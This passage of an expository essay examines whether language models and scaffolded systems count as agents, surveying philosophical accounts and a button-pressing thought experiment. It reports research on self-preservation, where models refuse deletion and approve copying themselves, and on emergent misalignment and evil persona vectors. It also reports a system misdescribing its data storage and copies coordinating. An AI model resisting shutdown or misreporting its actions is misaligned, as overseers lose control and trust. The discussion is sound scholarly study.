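Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the individuality condition, because people build, run and maintain them. A model's activity doesn't produce the model, or even directly affect it. It is also hard to say whether the thing that would have to sustain itself is the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform that text, or the hardware, whose continued existence doesn't depend on what it computes.

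Training a model on its own outputs affects the model, but developers decide when to do this and what counts as a good result, so the model still doesn't sustain itself.

The models fail the normativity condition because they are not precarious. A bacterium will degrade if it does nothing, but a model's behaviour has no effect on the file that stores its weights. During training, developers choose the formula that measures its errors. Barandiaran and Almendros see a symptom of this in how models handle mistakes. A model can often find an error in its earlier text if someone asks it to look, but they say it never notices the error otherwise.

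That last claim is out of date. Their own paper mentions that developers now build self-checking into reasoning models. When a scaffolded programming assistant runs a test that fails, the error message enters the context without a human asking for a second look. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the blocks experiment described earlier, wrote that it should probably measure again, although it didn't.

But the basic argument doesn't depend on how many mistakes a model catches. Even a model that noticed every failed test would be meeting a standard that matters to the programmer, and its own condition would be the same whether the test passed or failed.

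Barandiaran and Almendros are more willing to grant models their third condition, interactional asymmetry. A model does nothing until a prompt arrives, then follows a fixed, though partly random, path to the next token. But each token becomes part of the next input, so the model influences its own later behaviour. They list five extensions that developers use to build scaffolded systems: memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools, and interaction with other models. These make the model more of a source of its behaviour, so it partially meets the condition. They still don't count it as an agent, because it lacks individuality and norms of its own.

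A language model has been compared to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to regain his agency. The comparison suggests that a memory store could do the same for a model. But the character already had a body and aims of his own before he needed the notes.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models are not agents and that they perform operations rather than actions. In their terms, an agent defines its own actions, while an operation has a function only because someone outside assigns it one. They count writing a summary as an action when a person does it and as an operation when a machine does it.

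"Transforming Agency" calls a language model an "interlocutor automaton". The model works without supervision, which makes it automatic, but it can't define its own identity or norms, so it isn't autonomous. Its text has the structure of purposeful writing because people wrote the training text for their own purposes, and further training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. The paper also calls ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". The user's experience of a conversation is real, but the user imagines much of the partner, as in an imaginary conversation with an absent friend.

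Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to think of language models as collective intelligence without agency. They don't mean this view to belittle the technology, and they object to the phrase "stochastic parrots", partly because parrots are living agents and much more than mimics.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes the opposite view and describes such systems as having agency without intelligence. Van Lier replied in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023) that Floridi's idea of an agent is too broad. Floridi and his co-author Sanders count anything that initiates a change in its environment as an agent, and they accept that this does not distinguish a person from an earthquake.

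Van Lier also argued that ChatGPT produces meaningful text only together with a user who writes suitable prompts and checks the results. On this view, the model is a non-autonomous part of a "collaborative agent" under human supervision. This describes a chat assistant better than a scaffolded system, which may take hundreds of steps before anyone reads what it has done.

### Evolution and upbringing also give goals

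The stricter view depends heavily on the claim that a goal from training or a prompt is not the system's own. One reply is that nobody chooses their first goals. Evolution made bacteria swim towards sugar and people care for their children, and parents and teachers give people many of their other goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, accept that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer, either a programmer or, metaphorically, "mother nature".

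The reply refutes the simplest version of the claim, that a goal is a system's own only if it originated in that system, because by that standard no one has any goals of their own. But Barandiaran and Almendros don't require this, since they say that a system that creates its own norms can also accept commands and make external norms its own.

Their account doesn't depend on the bacterium's history either. If a chemist assembled an exact copy of a bacterium from scratch, sugar would be good for the copy straight away, even though the copy had no ancestors. Evolution explains why bacteria swim towards sugar, but sugar is good for them because they need it to keep going.

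On this view, a goal's origin matters less than its present role in the system. Often, little else in the system depends on a goal given in a prompt, so the goal is easy to replace. The GPT and Gemini models in Menon and colleagues' portfolio experiment stopped pursuing profit as soon as their instructions changed. Parents can't replace a grown child's ambitions just by giving new instructions, because the child's other habits, plans and attachments depend on those ambitions.

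Goals from training are harder to dismiss. Anthropic reported that Claude consistently avoids work that could contribute to harm. A tendency like that comes from the weights and doesn't need an instruction in the prompt, so it belongs to the system in roughly the way a temperament belongs to a person. It still isn't a norm in the strict sense, because the model is in the same condition whether or not it acts on the tendency. Developers do keep models that behave well and retire those that don't, but this selection among models explains why such tendencies become common without showing that acting on one is good for a particular model.

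The strict account has difficulty with the many human goals that do nothing for survival, and with those that work against it, such as completing a hunger strike. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain these goals through habits and identity. But if a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour can be a source of norms, some language models come closer to qualifying as agents.

Qwen3-235B, for example, mostly continued the pattern of purchases it had inherited from an older model. Each new purchase added to the record that made similar purchases likely, so in this very limited respect the pattern sustained itself. The pattern was a single habit, so it was not much of an identity, and there is no sign that the model would have acted to protect it.

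### A threshold that doesn't require life

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want a criterion that doesn't require life or consciousness, because artificial systems would have little chance of meeting either requirement. They take humans and higher animals as clear examples of agents, and say that an agent is a system that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on three factors:

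- Its accessible history is what this individual has learned and achieved.
- Its adaptive repertoire is the set of ways it can interact with its environment, which it can extend.
- Its external environment is everything that is not part of it.

These factors influence the agent's actions and goals, which change the factors in turn. The agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack every object it finds.

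This is not simply a weaker version of the three conditions, because it excludes the bacterium, Barandiaran and Almendros's standard example of an agent. In a footnote, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but lack the kind of autonomy that makes an agent. How such an organism reacts to light, for example, seems to depend entirely on its kind and not on what the individual has learned.

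In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that language models were not agents yet, even with tools. One of their examples was Coscientist, a scaffolded system that used GPT-4 to plan and carry out chemistry experiments. It could search the web, read documentation, run code and operate laboratory equipment, but it couldn't add to these four abilities. It also started each experiment with no memory of the last one.

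Their other example was the simulated town where one character organised a Valentine's Day party. Each character started with a paragraph about its personality, work and relationships. It stored its experiences, occasionally summarised them, and used them to make plans. The town's creators gave one character the idea for the party, but those who accepted an invitation changed their own plans to attend. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the characters fit their model and there is a case for calling them genuine agents within the simulation. The town's creators don't claim this, and compare the characters to animated Disney figures.

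Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest combining the two designs. The combined system would have Coscientist's access to the real world and the simulated characters' lasting memory, and could also write new tools or find new uses for old ones. They think such a system "can and should" be considered a potential realisation of artificial agency.

### What scaffolded systems have now

Current scaffolded systems seem able to have all of these additions, although particular products may lack some. The repertoire is the easiest to check. A programming assistant such as Codex can write a script, save it and run it later, which amounts to making a new tool. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil saw a first step towards this in Voyager, a 2023 system that combined old skills into new ones in the video game Minecraft.

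Systems differ more in the history they can access. Codex keeps a record of the task it is working on, and other memory systems store information for later use. But a system may not find and use what it has stored. The characters in the simulated town sometimes retrieved the wrong memory, and in the Hangman experiment only the private notes helped much.

Whether these systems form new goals is the hardest part to judge. A scaffolded system often divides its task into steps and revises them when it discovers something unexpected. If going to a party counts as a new goal for a simulated character, the revised steps should count too.

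For instance, a system that kept finding the wires swapped at the two buttons might start recording the time of each swap to predict the next one. Its own experience would have led it to do this without anyone asking. If it also kept the record for later tasks, it would be a good candidate for an agent under the threshold model. Neither a chat assistant that forgets each conversation nor a base model would be a good candidate.

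Another of Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's reservations was that people still prescribe what chatbots should learn and how. That remains largely true, but people also prescribe what schoolchildren should learn and how.

### Do the rules themselves change?

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a necessary but not sufficient condition for agency. It divides systems into three classes by how they turn inputs into outputs.

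A Class I system has no memory. It may strengthen or weaken its input, but apart from noise, one could work out the input from the output. A Class II system transforms the input irreversibly and can have a memory, but it follows a fixed rule T:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t),

where I is the input, R is the output and ε is noise. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's activity:

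Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ),

where G determines how the rule changes. Only Class III systems can be agents.

The main examples are simulated electronic components. A memristor's resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it. It has a memory, but its equations stay the same, so it is in Class II. Kagan and colleagues move it to Class III by adding a slow mechanism that adjusts its sensitivity to suit its recent activity. When they fed both versions a signal of rising frequency, the ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant value, while the adaptive version's increased.

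Applied to language models, the hierarchy gives two answers. The weights are a fixed rule and the context serves as a memory, which suggests Class II. But if the rule is the model together with its context so far, every output changes the rule, and even a base model writing a story is in Class III. (A similar question came up with the causal test, about whether news in the context changes a policy.)

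The same ambiguity affects the adaptive memristor, because the mechanism that adjusts its sensitivity also follows fixed equations. If we count the sensitivity as part of the memory, the component drops back to Class II. This is a problem for Kagan and colleagues, who want agency to be an objective feature of a system rather than something that depends on an observer's frame of reference.

They also classify thermostats inconsistently, putting classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control is another name for on/off control. Class II seems right, because knowing that the heater is on doesn't tell us whether the room is at 12 degrees or 15.

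### Parts that make one another

*A Matter of Time* develops the idea of self-production into a theory of how agency arises. A cell's enzymes, for example, control its chemical reactions. They wear out, and the cell replaces them through reactions that depend on other enzymes. The cell's organisation is closed in the sense that its parts produce the parts that keep it running, although it takes in matter and energy from outside. Because the parts act, decay and are replaced at different speeds, this closure exists only as a process over time.

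The theory separates four conditions that people often confuse:

1. Autonomy: the system regenerates the parts and structures that make its activity possible.
2. Goal-directedness: its behaviour tends to preserve the conditions it needs to continue.
3. Agency: it adjusts its exchanges with the environment in anticipation of possible futures, using an internal structure that it maintains itself.
4. Open-endedness: it can change what it senses, what it can do and the norms that define its success.

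A test for anticipation must show that something inside the system predicts the future and that changing it changes what the system does. A scaffolded system at the two buttons could pass this part. Its record helps to predict which button will work, and an experimenter can change which button the system presses by editing the record.

According to the theory, a trained language model on its own is not autonomous in the biological sense, because it doesn't make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, training, sensors or effectors, and it doesn't produce the norms for its own survival. A model could be part of a larger physical system that maintained its own sensors and controls and rebuilt the structures it needed to keep running, but the agent would then be the whole system rather than the model.

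A system doesn't become an agent just by copying itself. *A Matter of Time* discusses synthetic chemical compartments that grow and reproduce but lack the self-maintained anticipation that agency requires. It also points out that a factory can build robots without being autonomous. By the same reasoning, a scaffolded system would not become an agent by copying its files to another server.

### A system that has to pay its way

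Suppose a scaffolded system maintains its own memory by checking its notes, correcting them and deleting what it no longer needs. Its notes then affect how it writes later ones, so the system produces a small part of itself. This strengthens the case that the system has interactional asymmetry, and gives it the accessible history that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require. But the system doesn't produce its weights, scaffold or hardware, and errors in its notes don't threaten its existence.

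Suppose the system also has to pay for its computing time. Each press costs one credit, an open door earns two, and the server stops the system when its credits run out. Pressing left gains an average of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 credits per press with the usual wiring, but loses an average of 0.8 after a swap. A system that had 8 credits at the swap and kept pressing left would last ten more presses on average.

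Whether the door opens now affects whether the system keeps running, which looks a lot like normativity. But the same could be true of the script that always presses left, so the system must also respond to the threat that it will stop running. An experimenter could test this by deducting credits while the door is open and seeing whether the system starts to keep it shut. If it does so only because it was instructed to avoid running out of credits, then staying in credit is another goal that someone gave it.

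The system still differs from the bacterium. The operator chose to award credits for an open door and could change this tomorrow, whereas nobody can decide that a poison will nourish a bacterium. When the credits run out, the system stops but doesn't fall apart, and someone can restart it from its saved files. The credits also pay for maintenance that people carry out. People depend on farmers and builders too, but their own bodies turn the food into living tissue. So the system would still fail the individuality condition, and its need for credits would be at best an artificial version of normativity.

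A system that met all of these conditions might not be desirable. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that a system able to create its own norms could also revolt, and suggest that the absence of this ability may be an intended safety feature.

The credits would matter little to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil. In their model, a programmer can supply the first goals, so they would care more about whether the system used its notes to form new goals.

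## Which part would be the agent: the weights, the persona, the scaffold or the whole?

So far, "the system" has meant whatever was being judged at the time. When a scaffolded system presses a button, at least five things could be said to have pressed it. The weights produced the probabilities. The persona is the character who asked for the press. One running copy of the model processed this particular context, and the scaffold turned the resulting text into a press and recorded what happened. The fifth candidate is the whole deployed system, including its tools and instructions.

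We can compare the candidates by asking whether each one lasts as long as the behaviour we want to explain, contains the goal, and does anything. We can also imagine replacing the other parts and ask how much of the behaviour would remain.

Philosophers have mostly asked the related question of what would have beliefs and desires, if anything did. Their arguments apply fairly well to definitions of agency based on goals, but less well to those based on boundaries or self-maintenance.

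### The weights

Of these candidates, the weights last longest. The same weights can serve millions of conversations, and tendencies from training, such as Claude's avoidance of harmful work, show up across them. The weights also supply the skill, since a record of past actions is useless to a model that can't interpret it.

But the weights don't have any particular goal. One user may want a door open while another, using the same weights at the same moment, wants it shut. If the two requests are equally common, the weights' MEG towards an open door is 0 when measured over all conversations together.

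The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we don't talk to an abstract model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list three of his reasons. A model is a mathematical function that need not run anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across contexts for one set of beliefs and desires to fit. One could answer the first point by choosing a particular file on a particular disk, but a file does nothing until someone runs it. (The process that trained the weights is a separate candidate, which the causal test counts as an agent.)

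Suppose that after ten presses, the operator switches the scaffolded system to another company's model. The instruction and the record are still in the context, so the goal can survive the change of weights, and the new model can pursue it with the same information. But the new model may handle the goal differently. When Menon and colleagues gave newer models a context inherited from an older one, GPT-5.1 returned to the assigned goal, while Qwen3-235B mostly continued the old pattern.

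### A character in a text

If the weights serve too many goals, perhaps the agent is a character with only a few. The 2022 essay "Simulators", published under the name Janus, described a base model as an engine that can produce a vast range of characters to suit the context. The same year, Jacob Andreas argued that a model trained on human writing learns to represent the agents who might have written it. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chat assistants as playing roles. On this view, a model can write a murderer's confession without having the murderer's goals, just as a novelist can.

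The picture suits the base model and the woman at the door, since she wants to get through and the model only continues her story. Beckmann and Butlin point out that one could also conclude from the picture that there is no individual here at all, because the model is too unlike an agent and its characters are too short-lived.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this idea to trained assistants and credit it to the earlier authors. They hold that a model learns to simulate many characters during its first stage of training, and that further training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then mainly interact with. They think it is risky to ascribe goals to the model but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, as we do with characters in a story.

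Their evidence includes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code in answer to simple requests may start to express a wish to harm people. On their account, this happens because a malicious person is one sort of person who would write such code. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model does not become broadly malicious, presumably because following an instruction reveals little about someone's character. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training included no examples of this.

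These results support the claim that a model's representation of a character shapes what the assistant does, but they don't show that the character is the only source of aims. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing possibilities: the model could have inscrutable aims of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, or it could resemble an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. They are unsure how completely their account explains an assistant's behaviour. If the mask view were right, the persona would be a poor candidate for the agent, because the aims that explained its behaviour would be the model's.

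### Can a character act?

The woman at the door might do well on the causal test within her story. If she watches the electrician cross the wires, she presses the right-hand button, and if she learns that the buttons are dead, she may give up and go home. But the base model writes both her press and its result, so she adapts only to a fictional door, and a character in a novel could pass the test in the same way.

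The online post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* distinguishes such characters from chat assistants. Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, may move his readers but can't respond to them, whereas an assistant responds to what its user says. The post therefore calls assistants virtual entities rather than fictional ones. The important difference between the two buttons is who determines the results. In a scaffolded system, the persona's request leads to a real press, and what happens next depends on the door.

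Even a base model's character can gain a little of this power. In a forum comment, Dumas recalls anecdotes about generated stories in which a character produces a magic book, says that its contents will influence the rest of the story, and writes in it. The words do influence what follows, because they become part of the context from which the model generates the rest of the story.

### Is there a persona inside the model?

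Beckmann and Butlin argue that recent research has found personas to be more substantial than a handy description of some text, which would hardly count as part of the system. They divide the evidence among three hypotheses.

The first is that certain directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, influence its behaviour in nearly all contexts. When researchers shift the activations along an "evil" direction, the model becomes malicious, and shifting them back suppresses this. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes all the files in a folder. The model then named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. Training on file deletion can hardly have taught it that answer, so the malicious behaviour must already have been available. The preference probe mentioned earlier also suggests that a persona affects more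 than the tone of a model's replies, since the probe reverses when the model plays an evil character.

The second hypothesis is that a few such directions account for most of the differences between characters. Researchers prompted three open models to play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Explaining 70% of the variation took 4 dimensions in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the dimension that explained the most variation ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like demon and ghost, so the researchers called it the Assistant Axis. Beckmann and Butlin describe this evidence as promising but limited, because it comes from one study of fairly small models.

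According to the third hypothesis, this space has distinct regions that models tend to settle into and do not easily leave. The candidates are the assistant, the evil persona, and a persona that claims to be conscious. Chalmers named the last one Aura, after receiving emails from people who believed they had discovered such a being in their chats. In one test conversation, a model's activations moved steadily away from the assistant end of the axis as it began to talk like Aura, and when researchers limited this movement, the Aura-like talk disappeared. This shows that position on the axis matters, but it is weak evidence for a border between two regions, because we would also expect a steady drift in a space with no borders.

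Distinct regions of activation space would help to separate a persona from a role that the persona plays. An assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the character does not. So if a user asks the scaffolded system to play a vandal who jams doors, it may well keep the assistant's aims. If someone instead steered its activations into the evil region, its aims could change even though its weights, record and tools stayed the same.

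That is a good argument that the persona holds general aims, such as being helpful. But the specific aim often comes from elsewhere. If a user writes "now keep the door shut", the same helpful character will start pressing the broken button.

### One running copy

The next candidate is a single running copy of the model. Hardware is not a reliable way to pick one out, because one conversation can move between computers in different cities and one computer can process many conversations at once. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the question of physical location interesting but a dead end. That seems right for agency, because moving the computation to an identical machine doesn't change how the system chooses its actions.

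The alternative is a virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computation happens. The post about persisting interlocutors cites Chalmers's analogy to a shopping cart on Amazon's website, which is still one cart even though it may depend on many machines around the world.

Chalmers favours a slightly broader unit, the thread. Some products switch between models during a conversation, for example to use a reasoning model for one reply. Each switch starts a new virtual instance, but the thread continues because the new model continues the same conversation. Chalmers calls these entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The "quasi" means that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs and desires, whether or not they really do.

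The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run of the model to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind. They reply that the model also draws on activations from every earlier position in the text. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it has 64,000 such links, each carrying 128 numbers, to the previous hundred tokens. Some links of this kind carry plans, such as the rhyme word "rabbit", which Claude chose before writing the second line of the couplet mentioned earlier.

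This reply shows that the links are rich, but the transcript and the weights normally determine all of them. Beckmann and Butlin accept that when a conversation moves to another server, the program usually rebuilds the activations by rerunning the model on the transcript. So the dispute is about whether a lasting individual needs anything that the transcript can't restore. Coping with swapped wires doesn't require anything of that kind, because the record of presses is enough.

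If a different model takes over, it computes its own activations, and the plan to write "rabbit" may disappear. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a new mind has replaced the old one. In the two-button task, the new model might lose an unwritten plan to press right next, but the record of two failures would give it good reason to make the same plan. The thread is therefore the better unit for this task.

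Beckmann and Butlin also consider two ways to combine instances with personas. On the instance-persona view, a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds, one after the other. The second would begin with access to everything the first had said and planned, which they count against the view. On the model-persona view, Aura is a single mind wherever the same model produces it, so a user who loses an account and gets Aura to reappear in a new one has recovered the old companion, at least to some extent.

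They ran two small experiments on how a persona carries over from turn to turn, using Qwen 3 32B and a conversation that had drifted towards Aura. In the first, the model's position on the Assistant Axis seemed to reflect the user instead of the persona while the model read the user's messages. In the second, they kept the text the same but shifted the stored activations for the assistant's earlier words along the axis by about 15%. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the shift, and always said it was a language model with it. The model therefore reconstructs its persona partly from its own earlier activations, at least in this conversation.

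The model-persona view fits badly with the causal test. Suppose one helpful persona controls the same door in two conversations at different times, and only the first conversation includes a record of the wires being swapped. Unless someone passes that record to the second conversation, the persona there will keep pressing left. Beckmann and Butlin argue that one mind could have branches with different experiences. But if the branches can't use each other's results, the whole adapts no better than they do separately.

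### The scaffold and its memory

The scaffold stores the instruction and the record, selects what the model reads, and carries out the presses. It can keep doing all of this after someone replaces the model. But without a model, the scaffold has no output to act on, and if the model produces gibberish, the scaffold won't reliably open the door.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that a scaffold can turn a language model into a normal agent. They argue that an agent must meet four conditions. An observer must be able to distinguish it from its surroundings. It must stay the same agent during a session, although it may change, and also from one session to the next. And its descriptions and actions must not contradict one another. They name four "pathologies" of language models that get in the way:

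1. Statelessness: the model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the context includes it.
2. Stochasticity: the same prompt can produce different outputs.
3. Semantic sensitivity: a small change of wording can greatly change the behaviour.
4. Linguistic intermediation: the model receives information about the world, and acts on it, only through text.

Perrier and Bennett argue that memory and tools hide these problems without solving them. A memory store adds text to the context but doesn't change the model. Two systems can share one model but use separate or partly overlapping memory stores, and one system can switch between stores, which makes it hard to say how many agents there are. Tool logs help an observer trace what a system did, but the model may use the same tool differently after a slight change in its instructions. They conclude that it is hard to count these systems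 as agents under any criterion.

That conclusion is too strong. The model is stateless, but the scaffolded system has a state, which is its record. Even if memory is "just another form of context", as Perrier and Bennett say, a record of two failed presses in that context is what the system needs to adapt. The other problems are matters of degree. Menon and colleagues' systems hardly drifted from their goal, despite random sampling. Perrier and Bennett call the extent of the damage largely an empirical question, and ask developers to measure how stable each system is.

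The same pair developed one of their worries into a formal model in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026). A scaffold's state consists of the current context, the memory store, some on/off settings and any retrieved documents. A trait counts as active only if it can affect the model's next output. For example, suppose a system is supposed to care about privacy, but its privacy rules are in a memory store and the scaffold hasn't retrieved them. The trait is then stored but inactive. (One clause of the formal definition counts an entry as active if it merely exists in the store, but this conflicts with the paper's own example.)

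Traits can be present over a stretch of time in a weak sense, where each is active at some step, or in a strong sense, where all of them are active at the same step. The paper scores each sense by the share of stretches that meet its condition, and the strong score can never exceed the weak one.

The difference would matter in the two-button example. Suppose the user wants the door open on some days and shut on others, and the wiring varies too. The scaffold retrieves today's instruction for odd-numbered presses and the record of results for even-numbered ones. The weak score is then 1 because any two presses in a row include both texts, but the strong score is 0 because no single press does. The model knows what the user wants only at odd presses and which button works only at even ones. If all the combinations are equally common, it gets the desired result half the time, compared with 90%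 if it had both texts and knew the wiring. Yet it could correctly answer what the user wants or which button works if the question made the scaffold retrieve the relevant text.

The paper gives definitions and proofs but leaves measurement to later work. The Hangman experiment fits its account, because private notes that stayed in view worked much better than memory systems that had to look things up. The account also implies that a scaffold can store a goal that no running copy of the model is pursuing, so storing a goal isn't enough to make the scaffold the agent.

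### The whole deployed system

No part on its own does everything the causal test requires. With different weights, the system may use the same record less well. Without the record, it still has its goal but lacks information about the wiring. A different instruction gives it a different goal, and without the button tool it can only write about pressing. The behaviour belongs most clearly to the combination of these parts, which passed the test in the earlier discussion of the scaffolded system.

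"The whole" has no obvious boundary. It could include the servers, the staff who maintain them, the user who wrote the instruction, or tools that play no part in the task, such as an email tool. A reasonable way to set a boundary is to look for the smallest set of parts that still meets the definition of an agent. Nobody has published such an analysis for the two-button example, but under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the smallest set is fairly clearly a capable model, the instruction, the record, and enough of the scaffold to press the buttons and return the results. The persona isn't listed separately because it is part of how the model responds to the instruction and the record.

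This assembly doesn't last long. Over a year, the operator might replace the model, rewrite the instructions and clear the memory, leaving only the product's name unchanged. These changes hardly matter for a task of twenty presses, but they would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know whether the system that broke a promise in June is the same one that made it in January.

### What models say they are

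Another approach is to ask the system what it is. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested how far the answer depends on training. They trained five versions of each of five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues. These taught it that "I" refers to either its weights, the running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences, and explained when that thing would end. They filtered out any statement of a desire, intention or value.

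Hao and Ho then gave the models hypothetical choices. In one, a maintainer proposed ending one of these things, for example by deleting the weights. In others, the maintainer proposed shutting the model down and letting another system take over, or making an extra copy with no practical benefit. The results below are averages over the five models.

| Trained to identify with | Change in refusals to end it (percentage points) | Says an exact copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an exact copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves copying itself |
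|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Running process | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Nothing in particular (original models) | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |

The training largely determined the answers about exact copies. The weights version, for instance, was trained to treat anything with the same weights as "you". The refusals are more interesting, because none of the dialogues described ending as bad. As in the Pangolin result, a model that is told what would end it may behave like a character who would rather not end.

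A sixth version learned that it was its weights together with its tools, access and memory. No version identified with memory alone. In at least 85% of its answers, the sixth version identified an exact copy as itself. Learning that its tools were part of it didn't make it more inclined to keep them. When it had to choose three things to carry over to a new deployment, it included its tool connections 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the original models.

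Some of the averages also combine very different results. The original Gemma approved copying itself 69% of the time, while all five versions in the table did so 3% to 12% of the time. The original gpt-oss declined to decide in 28 of 32 trials, which Hao and Ho counted as not approving. They trained each version only once, and none of the models had tools or could carry out its choices.

The experiment is good evidence that self-description can't identify the agent. After only 150 training steps, versions of the same model, run in the same way, gave incompatible accounts of what they were. If there is one correct answer, most of those accounts were wrong. The original models denied that a copy would be them, but that probably reflects their training too. A system's description of its own parts can also be wrong. In an example from Perrier and Bennett's 2026 paper, a system says it never stores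 personal data while its memory module is writing the conversation to disk.

How a system describes itself may still affect what it tries to protect. If the weights version resisted deletion in its actions as well as its answers, an observer using the explanatory criterion would have reason to attribute to it a goal that the original model lacked. But the resistance would come from the model, context and tools, whatever the system called "I".

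### Could a group of copies be the agent?

METR reported in August 2026 on a case in which many running instances of an AI system exchanged messages and worked together, so the agent might also be larger than one deployed system.

Suppose each copy at the two buttons presses once, writes the result on a shared board, and then ends. No copy runs long enough to learn from its own failure. But if the first two presses of the left button fail, the third copy can read about both and press right. The group adapts to the wiring, although no copy could do so alone. Kenton and colleagues also treat a group as adapting in one of their examples, a firm that adjusts its prices to its customers.

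Sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A hundred identical copies with no board would all press left after a swap, because each would be as badly informed as the last. Copies of several different models could do well if they all read the board. The group would then look much like one scaffolded system that changes its model between presses and keeps its record on the board.

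The members also need compatible goals. If half of them work for a user who wants the door open and half for one who wants it shut, they can share every result and still have no common goal for the door. The board would then make each half better at undoing the other's work.

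## Why do the definitions give different verdicts?

A scaffolded system can meet one definition of an agent and fail another with the same behavior. In the table, "published" marks a verdict or measurement that researchers have reported for language models. "Derived" marks a verdict that comes from applying a definition, mostly to the two-button task.

| Criterion | Base model | Chat assistant | Scaffolded system |
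|---|---|---|---|
| It would act differently if its actions had different effects | Derived: no, if its supposed goal is an open door | Derived: no, unless the user passes on news of the wiring; its goal may then be a correct answer | Derived: yes, if it keeps a record of results and ignores the door once the buttons are dead |
| A goal predicts what it does | Derived: only weakly, unless there is an existing text to match | Derived: yes, for naming the working button, if the user sometimes follows the advice | Derived: yes, if it keeps a record of results |
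| It uses its full abilities towards an assigned goal | Not tested | Published: yes, for several models on a task with a one-message answer | Published: mostly not, though two models came close |
| Its preferences are consistent | Derived: no, because its characters disagree | Derived: roughly | Derived: probably, within one task |
| A Markov blanket separates it from its surroundings | Derived: yes, trivially | Derived: yes | Derived: yes, unless other programs edit its notes |
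| It maintains itself and has norms of its own | Published: no | Published: no | Published: no |
| It can extend its abilities and form new goals | Published in 2024: not yet | Published in 2024: not yet | Published in 2024: not yet for a chemistry system, arguably for simulated characters. Derived: more likely now |
| Its activity changes its own rule for turning inputs into outputs | Derived: depends on whether the context is part of the rule | Derived: the same | Derived: the same |

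The published verdicts on self-maintenance come from Barandiaran and Almendros, those on abilities from Everitt and colleagues, and those on new goals from van Lier and Muñoz-Gil. Two other published views don't fit the columns. Kulveit and colleagues treat language models in general as atypical active inference agents, and Perrier and Bennett think systems built on language models are hard to count as agents under any criterion.

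The verdicts in the last column don't contradict each other, because each row concerns a different property. Most of the differences come from five choices: what to hold fixed and for how long, which variables to include, which goals to allow, whether a goal must originate in the system, and whether agency requires meeting a threshold or comes in degrees.

### Changing one choice at a time

In the two-button task, we can change one of these choices while the system and its presses stay the same.

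**Time.** The verdict can depend on how long the observer watches. If a scaffolded system switches buttons after two failures in a row, and someone has just swapped the wires, its next two presses will match those of the always-left script. An observer who stops there will conclude that neither adapts. If both presses fail and the observer watches 18 more, the script will open the door about twice and the system about 16 times, so the observer will conclude that the system does adapt. That conclusion reverses if the observer treats the record of presses as another input to a fixed rule. Over several months, even the script counts as adapting if we include an engineer who would rewrite it.

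**Variables.** In an example from Kenton and colleagues, the three variables are a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the reading is correct. If a modeller includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the reading is its utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the reading instead makes the thermometer the utility. The same object can therefore be a decision, a utility or neither, depending on which other variables the model includes.

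The same thing happens with the two buttons. If the model includes the presses, the circuit and the door, the door is the system's utility. If the modeller leaves out the door, the circuit becomes the utility. If the modeller includes only the presses, the procedure finds no agent, because the model contains nothing for the policy to respond to.

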